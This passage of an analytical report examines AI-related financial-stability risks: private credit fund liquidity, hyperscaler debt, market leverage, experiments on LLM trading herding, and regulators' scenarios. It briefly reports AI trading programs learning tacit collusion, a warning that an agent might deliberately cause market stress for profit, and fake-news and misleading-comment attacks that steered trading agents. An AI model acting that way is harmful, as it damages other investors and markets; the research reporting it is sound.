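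Fang and colleagues found that the funds' cash and scheduled loan repayments could not cover repeated withdrawals of 5% a quarter. Powell reports that cash averaged 5.6% of net assets, enough to cover those withdrawals for about one quarter, while loans due within three months came to less than 0.5%. For each percentage point of net withdrawals, the funds sold about 0.9 points of unrated loans, which are hard to sell, and took on about 1.3 points of new debt. Together these exceed the withdrawals, perhaps because funds under pressure also rebuild their cash. A fund that borrows can avoid selling loans immediately, but its remaining investors are then left in a fund with more debt.

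Many companies repay loans early, so the funds receive more cash than the repayment schedule implies. Octus reports that Blue Owl's larger fund paid out $1 billion and received $3 billion in ordinary repayments. In the first quarter, BCRED took in $1.9 billion from investors and $2.6 billion from borrowers, which together exceeded the $3.2 billion of shares it bought back. It also invested over $4 billion. Even if these payments shrink, the funds could meet withdrawals for a while. The IMF estimated that selected non-traded BDCs had enough liquidity to cover capped withdrawals for five to seven quarters in a moderate shock.

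A fund that needs cash can therefore stop making new loans long before it has to sell old ones. This is safer for the fund but worse for companies that need to borrow, and it could lead to impaired lending (the fourth stage) without much forced selling. By October, the analyst Glenn Schorr considered weak new investment in these funds a more persistent problem than withdrawals.

So far, lenders have kept lending to the funds. In June, Blue Owl's larger fund borrowed $500 million for five years at 2.55 percentage points above Treasuries, slightly less than it had first expected to pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl Fund Hit by Redemptions Sells $500 Million Bonds* (2026). Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2026) argue in *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* that private credit funds do not currently have the kind of balance sheet that has made banks fragile in past crises.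 Even a non-traded BDC can make investors wait for their money, whereas banks promise to repay depositors on demand.

### AI companies' own debt

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. These bonds are the most visible part of what the companies owe, but the Bank estimates their total debts and commitments at over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, promises to buy equipment, guarantees and backup loans, as well as existing debt. Much of it is therefore not borrowed money, and the companies can pay some of it out of future income, but they may still owe it if AI earns less than they hoped.

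Some of the commitments are hard to find in company accounts. A hyperscaler might arrange for a separate company to borrow $20 billion and build a data centre, then sign a long lease and guarantee part of the debt. The $20 billion may not appear among the hyperscaler's own borrowings, although the lenders depend on its rent. If the project fails, the hyperscaler may have to pay while its other projects are also doing badly. Morningstar reports that the Bank has warned that such arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies can meet future obligations.

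Another problem is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal may be sensible if the developer later finds customers, but if it doesn't, the chip maker loses both a buyer and the value of its investment. The ECB warned in November that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge.

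The IMF found in April that hyperscalers and chip developers had strong finances, while data-centre operators and power producers were more sensitive to the cost of expanding quickly. The autumn sell-off supports that distinction, since traders of default insurance priced CoreWeave, a data-centre operator, as a far riskier borrower than a typical large technology company.

A lender to a data centre also has to judge how long its chips will stay useful. The IMF calculated from company accounts that hyperscalers spread the cost of their property and equipment over about seven years, but advanced chips may become obsolete sooner. Equipment that cost $70 billion loses $10 billion of value a year if it lasts seven years, and $17.5 billion a year if it lasts four. A capability announcement could speed up this loss of value. If a new model does the same work with far fewer chips, older chips may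 earn less rent, and loans that depend on that rent become riskier.

### Why the same lenders could lose in opposite cases

A shareholder who owns both software companies and AI builders can offset losses on one with gains on the other. A lender gets much less of this protection, because a borrower that does unusually well repays only what it owes.

A lender to both software companies and data centres could lose money whether AI does better or worse than expected. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares in each. If AI succeeds faster than expected, the software shares might fall by 20% and the data-centre shares rise by 20%, so the investor breaks even. A lender with $100 in each might lose $5 on the software loans and receive no extra interest from the data centres. If AI disappoints, the lender might lose $5 on the data-centre loans, while the software companies repay only what they owe.

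A cheap, capable model that anyone can download might hurt both groups of borrowers at once. Customers could use it to build their own software, and AI developers might need fewer chips, as investors feared after DeepSeek's release.

Private credit increasingly finances both software companies and AI infrastructure. The BIS noted in March that a third of private credit funds had lent to SaaS companies, and that their exposure to large technology and AI companies was also rising. The IMF expects insurers and private lenders to help pay for data centres. Blackstone describes itself as one of the world's largest investors in AI infrastructure, while its BCRED fund lends to software companies. If these investments belong to different funds, a loss in one fund does not automatically reduce the value of another. But investors who lose trust in a manager may withdraw from all of its funds.

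Banks and insurers also connect the funds. A bank may give a credit line to a BDC and lend to a data-centre developer, and an insurer may own bonds from both. The size of this overlap is unknown because most private lenders, unlike BDCs, do not report their loans publicly. Avalos and colleagues think trouble in software loans would be more likely to spread through these less visible lenders than through BDCs.

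### Borrowed money in the stock market

AI companies make up around half of the S&P 500 by value, so if their shares fell 40%, someone with $100,000 in an ordinary index fund would lose about $20,000. If they had not borrowed to invest, no lender would make them sell. The fund would not have to sell either, because the AI companies' weight would fall equally in the index and the fund. Concentration therefore spreads losses widely, but it causes forced selling only if investors withdraw their money or have borrowed.

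Individuals who borrow from a broker to buy shares can face margin calls. US rules generally let them borrow up to half the price of a share, after which their own stake must stay above 25% of the share's value. Someone who borrows $50 to buy a $100 share reaches that limit when the share falls to about $67. Nvidia's 17% fall in January 2025 would not have triggered a margin call for an investor who had borrowed half the price just before it, although brokers can set stricter limits. Its 47.5% fall in autumn 2026 would have triggered one for anyone who had borrowed the maximum at the peak.

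Leveraged exchange-traded funds have to trade much sooner. If these funds, which hold nearly $200 billion, all promised double the daily return of US shares, a 5% fall would make them sell about $20 billion. That is only about 0.02% of the US stock market, but many of the funds concentrate on a few companies. The IMF studied 14 heavily traded stocks, including Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices and Palantir, and found that those with more leveraged-fund exposure were more volatile only on days when the market was already moving sharply. In South Korea, such funds reportedly contributed to a 12% one-day fall in the main share index after the war with Iran began.

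Options may have a similar effect on a larger scale. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. If a dealer sells an investor the right to sell shares at $100, the dealer loses money when the price falls, and limits that loss by selling shares. The further the price falls, the more it sells. When dealers have mostly bought options from investors, they buy shares as prices fall, which steadies the market.

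The IMF reports that trading in US share options has reached almost 80% of the volume in the underlying shares, up by about 60 percentage points in ten years. About 60% of trading in S&P 500 options is in contracts that expire the same day. Around $600 billion is invested in strategies that sell many of these options, and this selling may stop suddenly when prices fall. Dealers can then switch within minutes from steadying the market to pushing it down.

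Hedge funds matter most for markets unrelated to AI. Their positions in government bonds and interest-rate contracts rose from less than $9 trillion in 2020 to over $18 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF, and ten funds account for more than a third of all hedge funds' gross positions. These totals count both sides of a trade. A fund that buys a $100 bond and sells a $100 contract on the same bond has $200 of positions but little exposure to the bond's price. It may still have to post more collateral if the two prices diverge, or if its lenders demand it after the fund loses money on shares. In early 2020, hedge funds sold an estimated $172 billion of Treasuries as they exited such trades, which helped push yields up quickly.

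In November 2026 the Bank of England still considered hedge-fund leverage high by historical standards, although the funds' net borrowing against government bonds had fallen somewhat since July. Hedgeweek had reported leverage at a five-year low that month. The two assessments may be consistent, since a fund can cut its bets on shares while keeping large positions in bonds. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified some of the autumn's price movements as they reduced their borrowing, but that little of this spread to other markets.

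## Experiments and field data on whether AI traders herd

Borrowed money can make investors sell at the same time even if they disagree about the news. If many investors ask the same few AI models what an announcement means, the models could also lead them to agree and place the same trades within seconds, before anyone has checked whether the models' answers are right.

Suppose 1,000 investors each decide independently whether to buy or sell a share, with an even chance of either. The numbers of buyers and sellers will typically differ by about 30, so nearly all the orders cancel out. If they all follow the same recommendation from one model, they all buy or all sell, and the difference is 1,000.

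Such herding can arise in three ways. Investors may use the same model, and so tend to make the same mistakes. They may use different models but feed them the same data, such as a false news report. Or their trading programs may learn, over many trades, how to respond to one another. A wider choice of models protects against one model's mistakes, but not against a false report that every model reads. Traders don't need to copy each other in any of these cases, although the best-known laboratory test measures copying.

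### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) put four language models through a trading experiment that 32 finance professionals in London had already taken part in. An asset is worth either 0 or 100 and starts trading at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the current price and all earlier trades. They state what they would do on each signal, a computer picks one trader to trade, and the price adjusts.

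The experiment has two versions. In one, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders have no financial incentive to ignore their own signals and copy others. In the other, traders know that something has changed the asset's value, but the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15% chance of this. The price therefore moves too little after each trade, and copying can be profitable.

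| Share of decisions | Professionals, copying never pays | AI, copying never pays | Professionals, copying can pay | AI, copying can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the trader stayed out of the market on one or both signals. The AI figures are averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The models never followed the crowd, but the professionals rarely did either, so replacing them with AI could have reduced herding only slightly in this experiment.

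The models also avoided copying because they failed to use the information in earlier trades. In one session, the earlier trades were four buys and one sale, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 used its own signal but ignored the trades, valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83. Each buy by a trader who probably has a signal multiplies the odds of the high value by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Three more buys than sales therefore turn even odds into about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal cuts those odds to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth more than its price, so the right decision was to buy on either signal. Copying would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they did not copy in any of them.

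Once Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Financial firms are likely to tune their models for profit, so the models they would use may be closer to these. In simulated markets of such traders, prices usually reached the correct value faster. But in a few runs, the first signals were wrong, all the traders followed them, and prices stayed far from the correct value.

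Changing the models' pay or the randomness of their answers made little difference, but changing the colours of the signals did. The models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in only 50.8% when the colours were reversed, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. After the reversal, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

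Claude 3.5's mistake is the most worrying result for financial stability, because every copy of the model made it without imitating the others. The design also limits what the low rate of copying can prove, because each trader had a separate signal and those who followed their signals often traded in opposite directions. An AI announcement gives everyone the same signal, so traders who follow their own signal 97% of the time would nearly all trade the same way.

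### How alike are different models?

To measure shared errors, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 descriptions of market situations. They removed the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, then compared what was left. If N traders' leftover trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

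σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding traders shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first term, ρσ². In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Even a very large group of such models would therefore cancel out errors only about as well as two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

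More capable models resembled one another more, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, buying models from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs compared all come from the same seven models.

Other researchers found much more disagreement. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had models from six providers predict share returns from the same news headlines. They attribute the substantial variation in predictions to systematic differences in causal reasoning rather than random noise. Trading volume was higher in shares on which the models disagreed.

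The two findings are compatible, since a correlation of 0.48 still allows for a lot of disagreement. The study of headlines also covered everyday company news, whereas a market scare usually begins with something more dramatic.

Models can also agree on the facts and still make the same poor decision. In an experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing unrelated pictures. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of the odds. The tone of news coverage might have a similar effect on many models at once, even if they all interpret the announcement correctly.

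### Simulated markets with AI traders

In *LLM Trading* (2025), markets of language models kept prices close to the asset's true value and produced smaller bubbles than markets of people. But as Hansen and Lee point out, the traders knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate that value. Nobody has that information about a software company whose customers may soon replace its product.

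Results from other simulations depend heavily on the set-up. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a laboratory market with six traders and fifty periods, and reports that behaviour varied widely between models. In a similar experiment that Hansen and Lee cite, AI traders produced calmer prices than people did, but the result changed with the instructions and the models' settings. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a simulation in which AI traders on a social network formed bubbles.

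Ross and colleagues tested how AI traders respond to incorrect news. Their simulated market has one asset, whose true value jumps from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. All the traders initially buy and sell at random. As the researchers replaced more of them with copies of a language model, the price moved closer to the true value. With only AI traders, the price differed from the true value by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model.

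The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the traders' estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. If the estimate is 120 and the price is 100, a trader who believes the estimate is 25% too high will value the asset at 96 and sell, when the right decision is to buy. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was now five to seven times as large as in the market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

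Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a market misreading an announcement, but its conditions were extreme. The comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how well models follow instructions. No trader had both better information and the money to buy what the others were selling. Real news usually provokes disagreement. False stories also don't always change trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacker kept refining fake financial news to fool a trading agent. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade.

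### Programs that learn to hold back

Many trading programs do not read news and learn only from their profits and losses. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market of such programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and gradually favouring those that had earned the most. They had private information about the asset's value, but large orders moved the price and revealed part of that information. The programs learned to earn more than traders should earn when they compete, without any agreement or communication.

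A simplified example shows how two trading programs can both earn more by buying less. Suppose both have information that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and each million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3.3 million shares, the price rises to about $106.70, and each earns about $11 million. If each buys only 2.5 million, the price stops at $105 and each earns $12.5 million. But a program that buys 3.75 million while the other buys 2.5 million earns about $14 million, so each has an incentive to buy more.

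Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways the programs can overcome this temptation. One is punishment. If the price moves more than expected, the other programs respond by trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. The other is a shared learning bias. For example, a program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may stop making such trades, and programs that learn in the same way can all end up trading too cautiously.

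The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers rule out. His objection to the word is fair, but other investors still trade at less accurate prices.

This behaviour is almost the opposite of a rush to sell, because the programs trade too little on what they know and prices absorb news too slowly. The programs also need many repetitions to learn, and major AI announcements are rare. The main danger would be that a price move after an announcement resembles a rival's aggressive trading and leads the programs to trade aggressively too.

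### What happens to trading when ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the stock market, such as a software bug, so researchers can estimate how it affects real investors by comparing trading during outages with trading at other times. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao of SMU, a university in Singapore, found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Prices also varied less in the short run during the outages, but use of ChatGPT made prices more informative in the long run, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025).

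Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, looked for herding among private individuals during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The study compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, across 2,340 US stocks. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest market-wide movement explained 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times.

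Volatility was 9% lower during ChatGPT outages, and its market-wide component was 27.5% lower. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individuals tended to be followed by further price falls over the next few minutes and a recovery within days, which suggests overreaction. This pattern was weaker during outages. The study concludes that ChatGPT turns individuals' separate mistakes into a market-wide risk.

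A 5.6% fall in individuals' trading seems unlikely to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter, because institutions trade too. The sample has millions of trades but only 21 outages, so a few unusually calm afternoons could account for much of the difference in volatility.

The more direct evidence on herding is also weak. If ChatGPT led individuals to buy or sell together, their orders should have been less one-sided during outages, but the study found no significant change. The balance between their buying and selling was steadier when ChatGPT was available, which the study presents as a sign of similar trading. In the example of 1,000 investors, however, herding makes that balance swing more, so a steadier balance could equally indicate less herding. The study also cites research finding that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT made investors' holdings more correlated and their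 portfolios more volatile.

Jiawei Wang, in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, found signs that prices absorb information more slowly during language model outages. That is compatible with overreaction, since a tool can speed up price movements and sometimes make prices move too far. In Wang's model, wider use of language models first makes prices more accurate, then less accurate as users' errors become more alike.

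Outages of a single service are a weak test because an investor who loses ChatGPT can switch to another model. *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?*, a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, therefore covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LeCompte (2026) describes the design in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. The three services account for nearly 80% of language-model use, and the researchers separate failures of one provider from failures of several at once. They match outages between March 2023 and November 2025 with company news, and compare each share's daily return with that of similar shares.

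If AI tools help investors react to news, prices should move less on the day of an outage and catch up later. If the tools cause overreaction, prices should also move less at first during an outage, but less of that move should reverse. Daily returns are enough to distinguish between these outcomes, but not to show whether investors placed the same trades within seconds of each other.

Outage studies also reveal little about programs already running. *AIDA* (2026) matches a registry of 5,868 AI outages with trading on two cryptocurrency networks. During OpenAI outages, traders on one network launched new programs at 76% of the normal rate, while existing bots kept trading. Automated programs are the most likely to react within seconds, so outage studies may miss the fastest herding.

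A model may also interpret news too late to move the price. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, had AI models read news about companies in the S&P 500. The commercial models' readings correlated weakly (about 0.075) with overnight price moves, but not with moves after the market opened. Other traders had already reacted to the news, and the prices do not show whether those traders used AI.

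### Testing a real AI announcement

None of these experiments or outage studies examined a capability announcement. Investors took a week to react to DeepSeek but reacted to Kimi K3 immediately. Wider use of AI to read the news could explain the faster reaction, but investors had also learned from DeepSeek to watch for such releases, and share prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

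Researchers could cheaply test in a laboratory whether AI traders herd. They could give the same announcement to many copies of several models, each with a different portfolio, and count how many sell the same shares. The announcement would have to be fictional or published after the models were trained, because their training data may include events such as Nvidia's 17% fall after DeepSeek's release. This is a common problem. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which AI traders' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51–62% once the test moved past the end of their training data.

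The same survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets, and none that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. To detect herding after an announcement, regulators would need the time of each order, the model and version behind it, and the news the model had processed. They could then compare investors with similar portfolios who used the same model, different models or no AI.

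If users of one model sold the same shares much more often than everyone else, the model would be the likely cause. If users of different models sold together but investors without AI did not, the models probably shared a bias or drew on the same misleading report. If investors without AI sold too, the announcement may have given all of them good reason to sell.

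## Assessments and stress scenarios from central banks and regulators

Central banks and regulators have warned that investors have crowded into the same expensive AI shares, so bad news could hit all of them at once. They have also warned, often in the same document, that AI tools could make traders buy and sell alike. The ECB's November 2026 review, for example, has a special feature on AI adoption that covers both the financial industry and the rest of the economy.

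A crash in AI shares and herding by AI traders are separate risks, and either could happen without the other. AI traders could herd in wheat or government bonds, for example. The remedies also differ, since limits on borrowing make a fall in AI shares less dangerous, whereas rules for trading software would not help an investor who had borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia.

### Warnings that AI will make traders act alike

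Gary Gensler, who headed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to January 2025, did the most to publicize the warning about herding. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), he and Lily Bailey argued that financial firms might come to rely on the same few datasets and model suppliers, and so make the same mistakes together. In an October 2023 interview, Gensler called it "nearly unavoidable" that AI would set off a financial crisis within a decade. No rule against herding followed. The SEC's main AI proposal under him dealt with conflicts of interest at brokers and advisers, and the agency withdrew it in June 2025.

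The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (IMF, 2024) said AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress. It advised authorities to consider further measures to prepare for potentially transformative changes. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, listed market correlations among four main AI-related weaknesses. The others were reliance on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance.

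The Bank of England published a list of AI-related risks in April 2025, covering the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, its use in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. It also said that a trading program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about.

### The Bank of England and Parliament

A year later, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, compared these dangers with how firms were using AI. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (Bank of England, 2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for lending decisions, insurance underwriting or their main trading and investment activities. One important reason was that firms considered the models too unpredictable and too hard to interpret to be worth the risk.

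The committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly. It was especially concerned about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because a firm deciding whether to use one may ignore the costs to everyone else. For example, 50 firms might each gain $10 million a year from agents that sell faster when prices fall, while the agents together cause $1 billion of losses, mostly for other investors. Each firm would still have a reason to use the agents, even though the firms' total gain would be only $500 million. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, to study agents in payments and financial markets.

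The finding that firms made little use of advanced AI is more reassuring about banks and insurers than about markets as a whole. The Bank and the FCA survey the firms they regulate, but foreign hedge funds and other firms they do not regulate do much of the trading in US shares, although the Bank meets some of these firms informally. The survey would also not cover private individuals who ask ChatGPT what to buy.

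Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation would let regulators oversee the providers' services to financial firms. The committee did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use these powers, which it had held for over a year.

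Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The letter lists a 2022 discussion paper, 2023 principles for managing the risks of banks' models, regular surveys, and a forum in which firms and officials study "AI accelerated contagion" in markets. Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank is developing a range of AI scenarios so that its general stress tests cover them. Breeden wrote that the Treasury was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and had designated none.

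The Bank has been active, but mostly through research, monitoring and guidance, and none of its work limits how a fund may use AI to trade. Breeden says the Bank will act when action is justified. Waiting is risky because the Bank's own committee thinks adoption might speed up suddenly, and the clearest evidence of herding would come from a market fall. Designating AI suppliers would do more to address outages than herding, since a reliable model can still give thousands of traders the same bad advice.

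The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate markets and find out when AI agents would herd and make a stress worse. Breeden suggests that this work could explore how to build public-policy goals into the agents' objectives. A firm would have little reason to adopt a less profitable objective if its rivals did not, so regulators would probably have to require firms to do so. The results will also depend on which agents the Bank simulates. Hansen and Lee's models, for example, never followed the crowd until the researchers told them when doing so was profitable.

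### Warnings about the price of AI shares

Officials have become more concerned about AI shares as the industry's debts have grown. The *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (IMF, 2025) said that risky assets were priced well above fundamentals, based on valuation models. In December 2025 the Bank of England estimated that US share valuations were at their most stretched since the dotcom bubble. It warned that a correction could now cause losses on loans as well as shares, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025).

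The Bank of England's March 2026 record describes two separate bouts of selling early that year. Hyperscalers' shares came under pressure because investors doubted the returns on AI spending and worried about the debt needed to finance it. Software shares fell "in the context of news around rapid AI innovation", as investors feared that AI would disrupt the companies' business.

By July, the Bank of England had found that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). In November, the Bank reported repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It linked these swings to uncertainty about profits and the pace of data-centre building. Its discussion of more capable AI agents and open-weight models concerns cyberattacks and operational failures, not share prices.

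In April 2026 the IMF judged the possible effect of an AI investment slowdown on financial stability to be "modest currently", but in October it named an AI correction as one of three main risks, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) explain in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that faltering investment and profits could set off the correction, and that borrowing and circular deals could make it worse.

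The IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors led by hyperscalers put about $300 billion of equity into weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and secured promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If an AI firm gets into trouble, a hyperscaler can lose its investment, its loan and the expected orders together, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk", according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. The potential loss on these orders is smaller than $1.4 trillion, because that figure is revenue spread over future years and the hyperscalers would have had to spend money to meet the orders.

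None of the IMF's three risks necessarily threatens stability by itself. 耿 and 刘 (2026) write in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a Chinese account of the October report, that the risks become systemic if weaknesses in the financial system amplify them and damage the supply of credit.

The ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb a shock and is more worried about non-bank investors. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) notes that protections against system-wide risk are less developed for these investors. In May the ECB had described how funds invested in US technology shares could be forced to sell because they hold little cash and some use leverage. For example, a fund that keeps 2% of its assets in cash and faces withdrawals of 5% has to sell 3% of its assets.

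ECB economists wrote in an August blog post that an AI stock correction was likely but its timing unpredictable, according to Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely*. TechCentral.ie reports that Europeans hold about €440 billion of these stocks, often without having chosen them.

Another special feature in the ECB's November review covers large stock-market listings and passive investing, in which funds copy an index. When a huge company joins an index, these funds have to buy its shares and can pay for them by selling a little of everything else. If the company makes up 1% of the index, a fund with $100 billion must buy $1 billion of its shares, whatever the fund's managers think they are worth. Listings also have a benefit, because once an AI developer is in the index, ordinary shareholders own part of the company that gains when AI displaces other companies.

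### What the scenarios assume

Central banks and regulators use scenarios to estimate how much damage a market fall could do. The scenarios below have different starting points and measure different outcomes, so their results cannot be ranked by severity.

| Institution | Assumed shock | How it spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | US shares fall by 45% | Corporate credit spreads widen by 350 basis points | UK output falls, about half of it because of wider spreads and 36% because of the fall in shares |
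| IMF, October 2026 | General adverse scenario for banks | Losses reduce banks' capital | Banks with 22% of global banking assets end up below regulatory limits |
| ECB, May 2026 | "Severe shock" to private credit | Riskier loans, bonds and shares lose value | "Limited" direct losses, larger ones from spillovers |

The Bank's scenario is much harsher than anything AI news has yet caused. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record, about a quarter of the fall the scenario assumes. Wider spreads would also take time to hurt companies, because most pay the higher rate only when they take out a new loan. The Bank of England estimated in March that about a quarter of private-credit and other high-risk company loans would come due by the end of 2027. If borrowers refinanced a quarter of $100 billion of such loans by then, an extra 350 basis points would cost them about $875 million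 a year, compared with $3.5 billion if they refinanced all of it.

In the IMF's stress test, banks that would fall below regulatory limits held 22% of banking assets, up from 18% a year earlier. These banks would not necessarily fail, but they would probably have to lend less. The test simulates a broad downturn, so it shows how well banks could absorb a further shock, not how likely AI is to cause one.

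The ECB's result suggests that lenders' direct losses may be a poor measure of the danger. Insurers and pension funds would lose more when leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares fell in response, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. These institutions rarely face a rush of withdrawals, so they can often wait for prices to recover, but they may have to raise cash for margin calls on derivatives.

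Of these institutions, only the Bank of England explicitly names capability news as a cause of falling prices, in its March record and its July report. The IMF expects the trouble to start with disappointing investment and profits, while the ECB expects it to start with disappointing adoption. None of the three scenarios in the table starts with an AI product that works better than expected.

The omission matters because a bank that had tested only for disappointment about AI, which mainly threatens loans to data centres, could be unprepared for defaults by software companies. A useful test could assume that a tenth of software loans default in a year when chip shares rise. The scenarios Breeden describes cover AI development as well as investment and could include such a case.

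### Trading halts

Repricing is how a market takes in news, so regulators have little reason to prevent it (stage 1). Once the whole market is falling (stage 2), US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index closed 4.4% lower on 5 November 2026, well short of the first threshold.

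A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, usually by 5% for large companies. The average moves with the price, so a share can lose 17% over a day without a pause if it falls steadily enough.

Trading halts give buyers time to read the news and lenders time to collect margin. They are useful against programs that sell in response to one another within seconds, but they do not reduce anyone's debt. They can also hasten a fall if investors sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. China introduced a halt in January 2016 and abandoned it after it closed the market on two of the first four trading days. In the United States, falls of 7% and 13% do not halt trading after 3:25 p.m., about when leveraged exchange-traded funds begin their heaviest trading.

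### Margin rules and redemption limits

Tools for stage 3 reduce the need to sell. One is to set higher margins in calm times, so that lenders do not have to raise them in a crisis. The indebted fund in the earlier example had to sell $15 of stock after a 5% fall, or $35 if its lender raised the margin from 25% to a third. If the margin had been a third from the start, the fund could have held only $75 of stock and would have had to sell $7.50. However, higher margins mean that funds can buy less in ordinary times, which may make shares harder to trade.

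Events in the UK in March 2026 offer some evidence that buffers work. In autumn 2022, funds that pension schemes use to match their future payments had to sell UK government bonds in a rush, and regulators later made them keep more cash and collateral ready. When the war with Iran pushed the ten-year UK yield up by 74 basis points, these funds held up, which the Bank of England attributes partly to the new rules. Hedge funds, which have no equivalent buffer requirement, cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21% and added to the rise in yields. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups hold different bonds. The rise also took about a month, which gave everyone time to find cash.

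The Bank has consulted on ways to make this borrowing safer, including minimum haircuts. A haircut is the part of a bond's value that the lender will not lend against. With a haircut of 2%, a fund needs £2 of its own money to hold £100 of bonds. With no haircut, it needs almost none, so a small loss can force it to sell.

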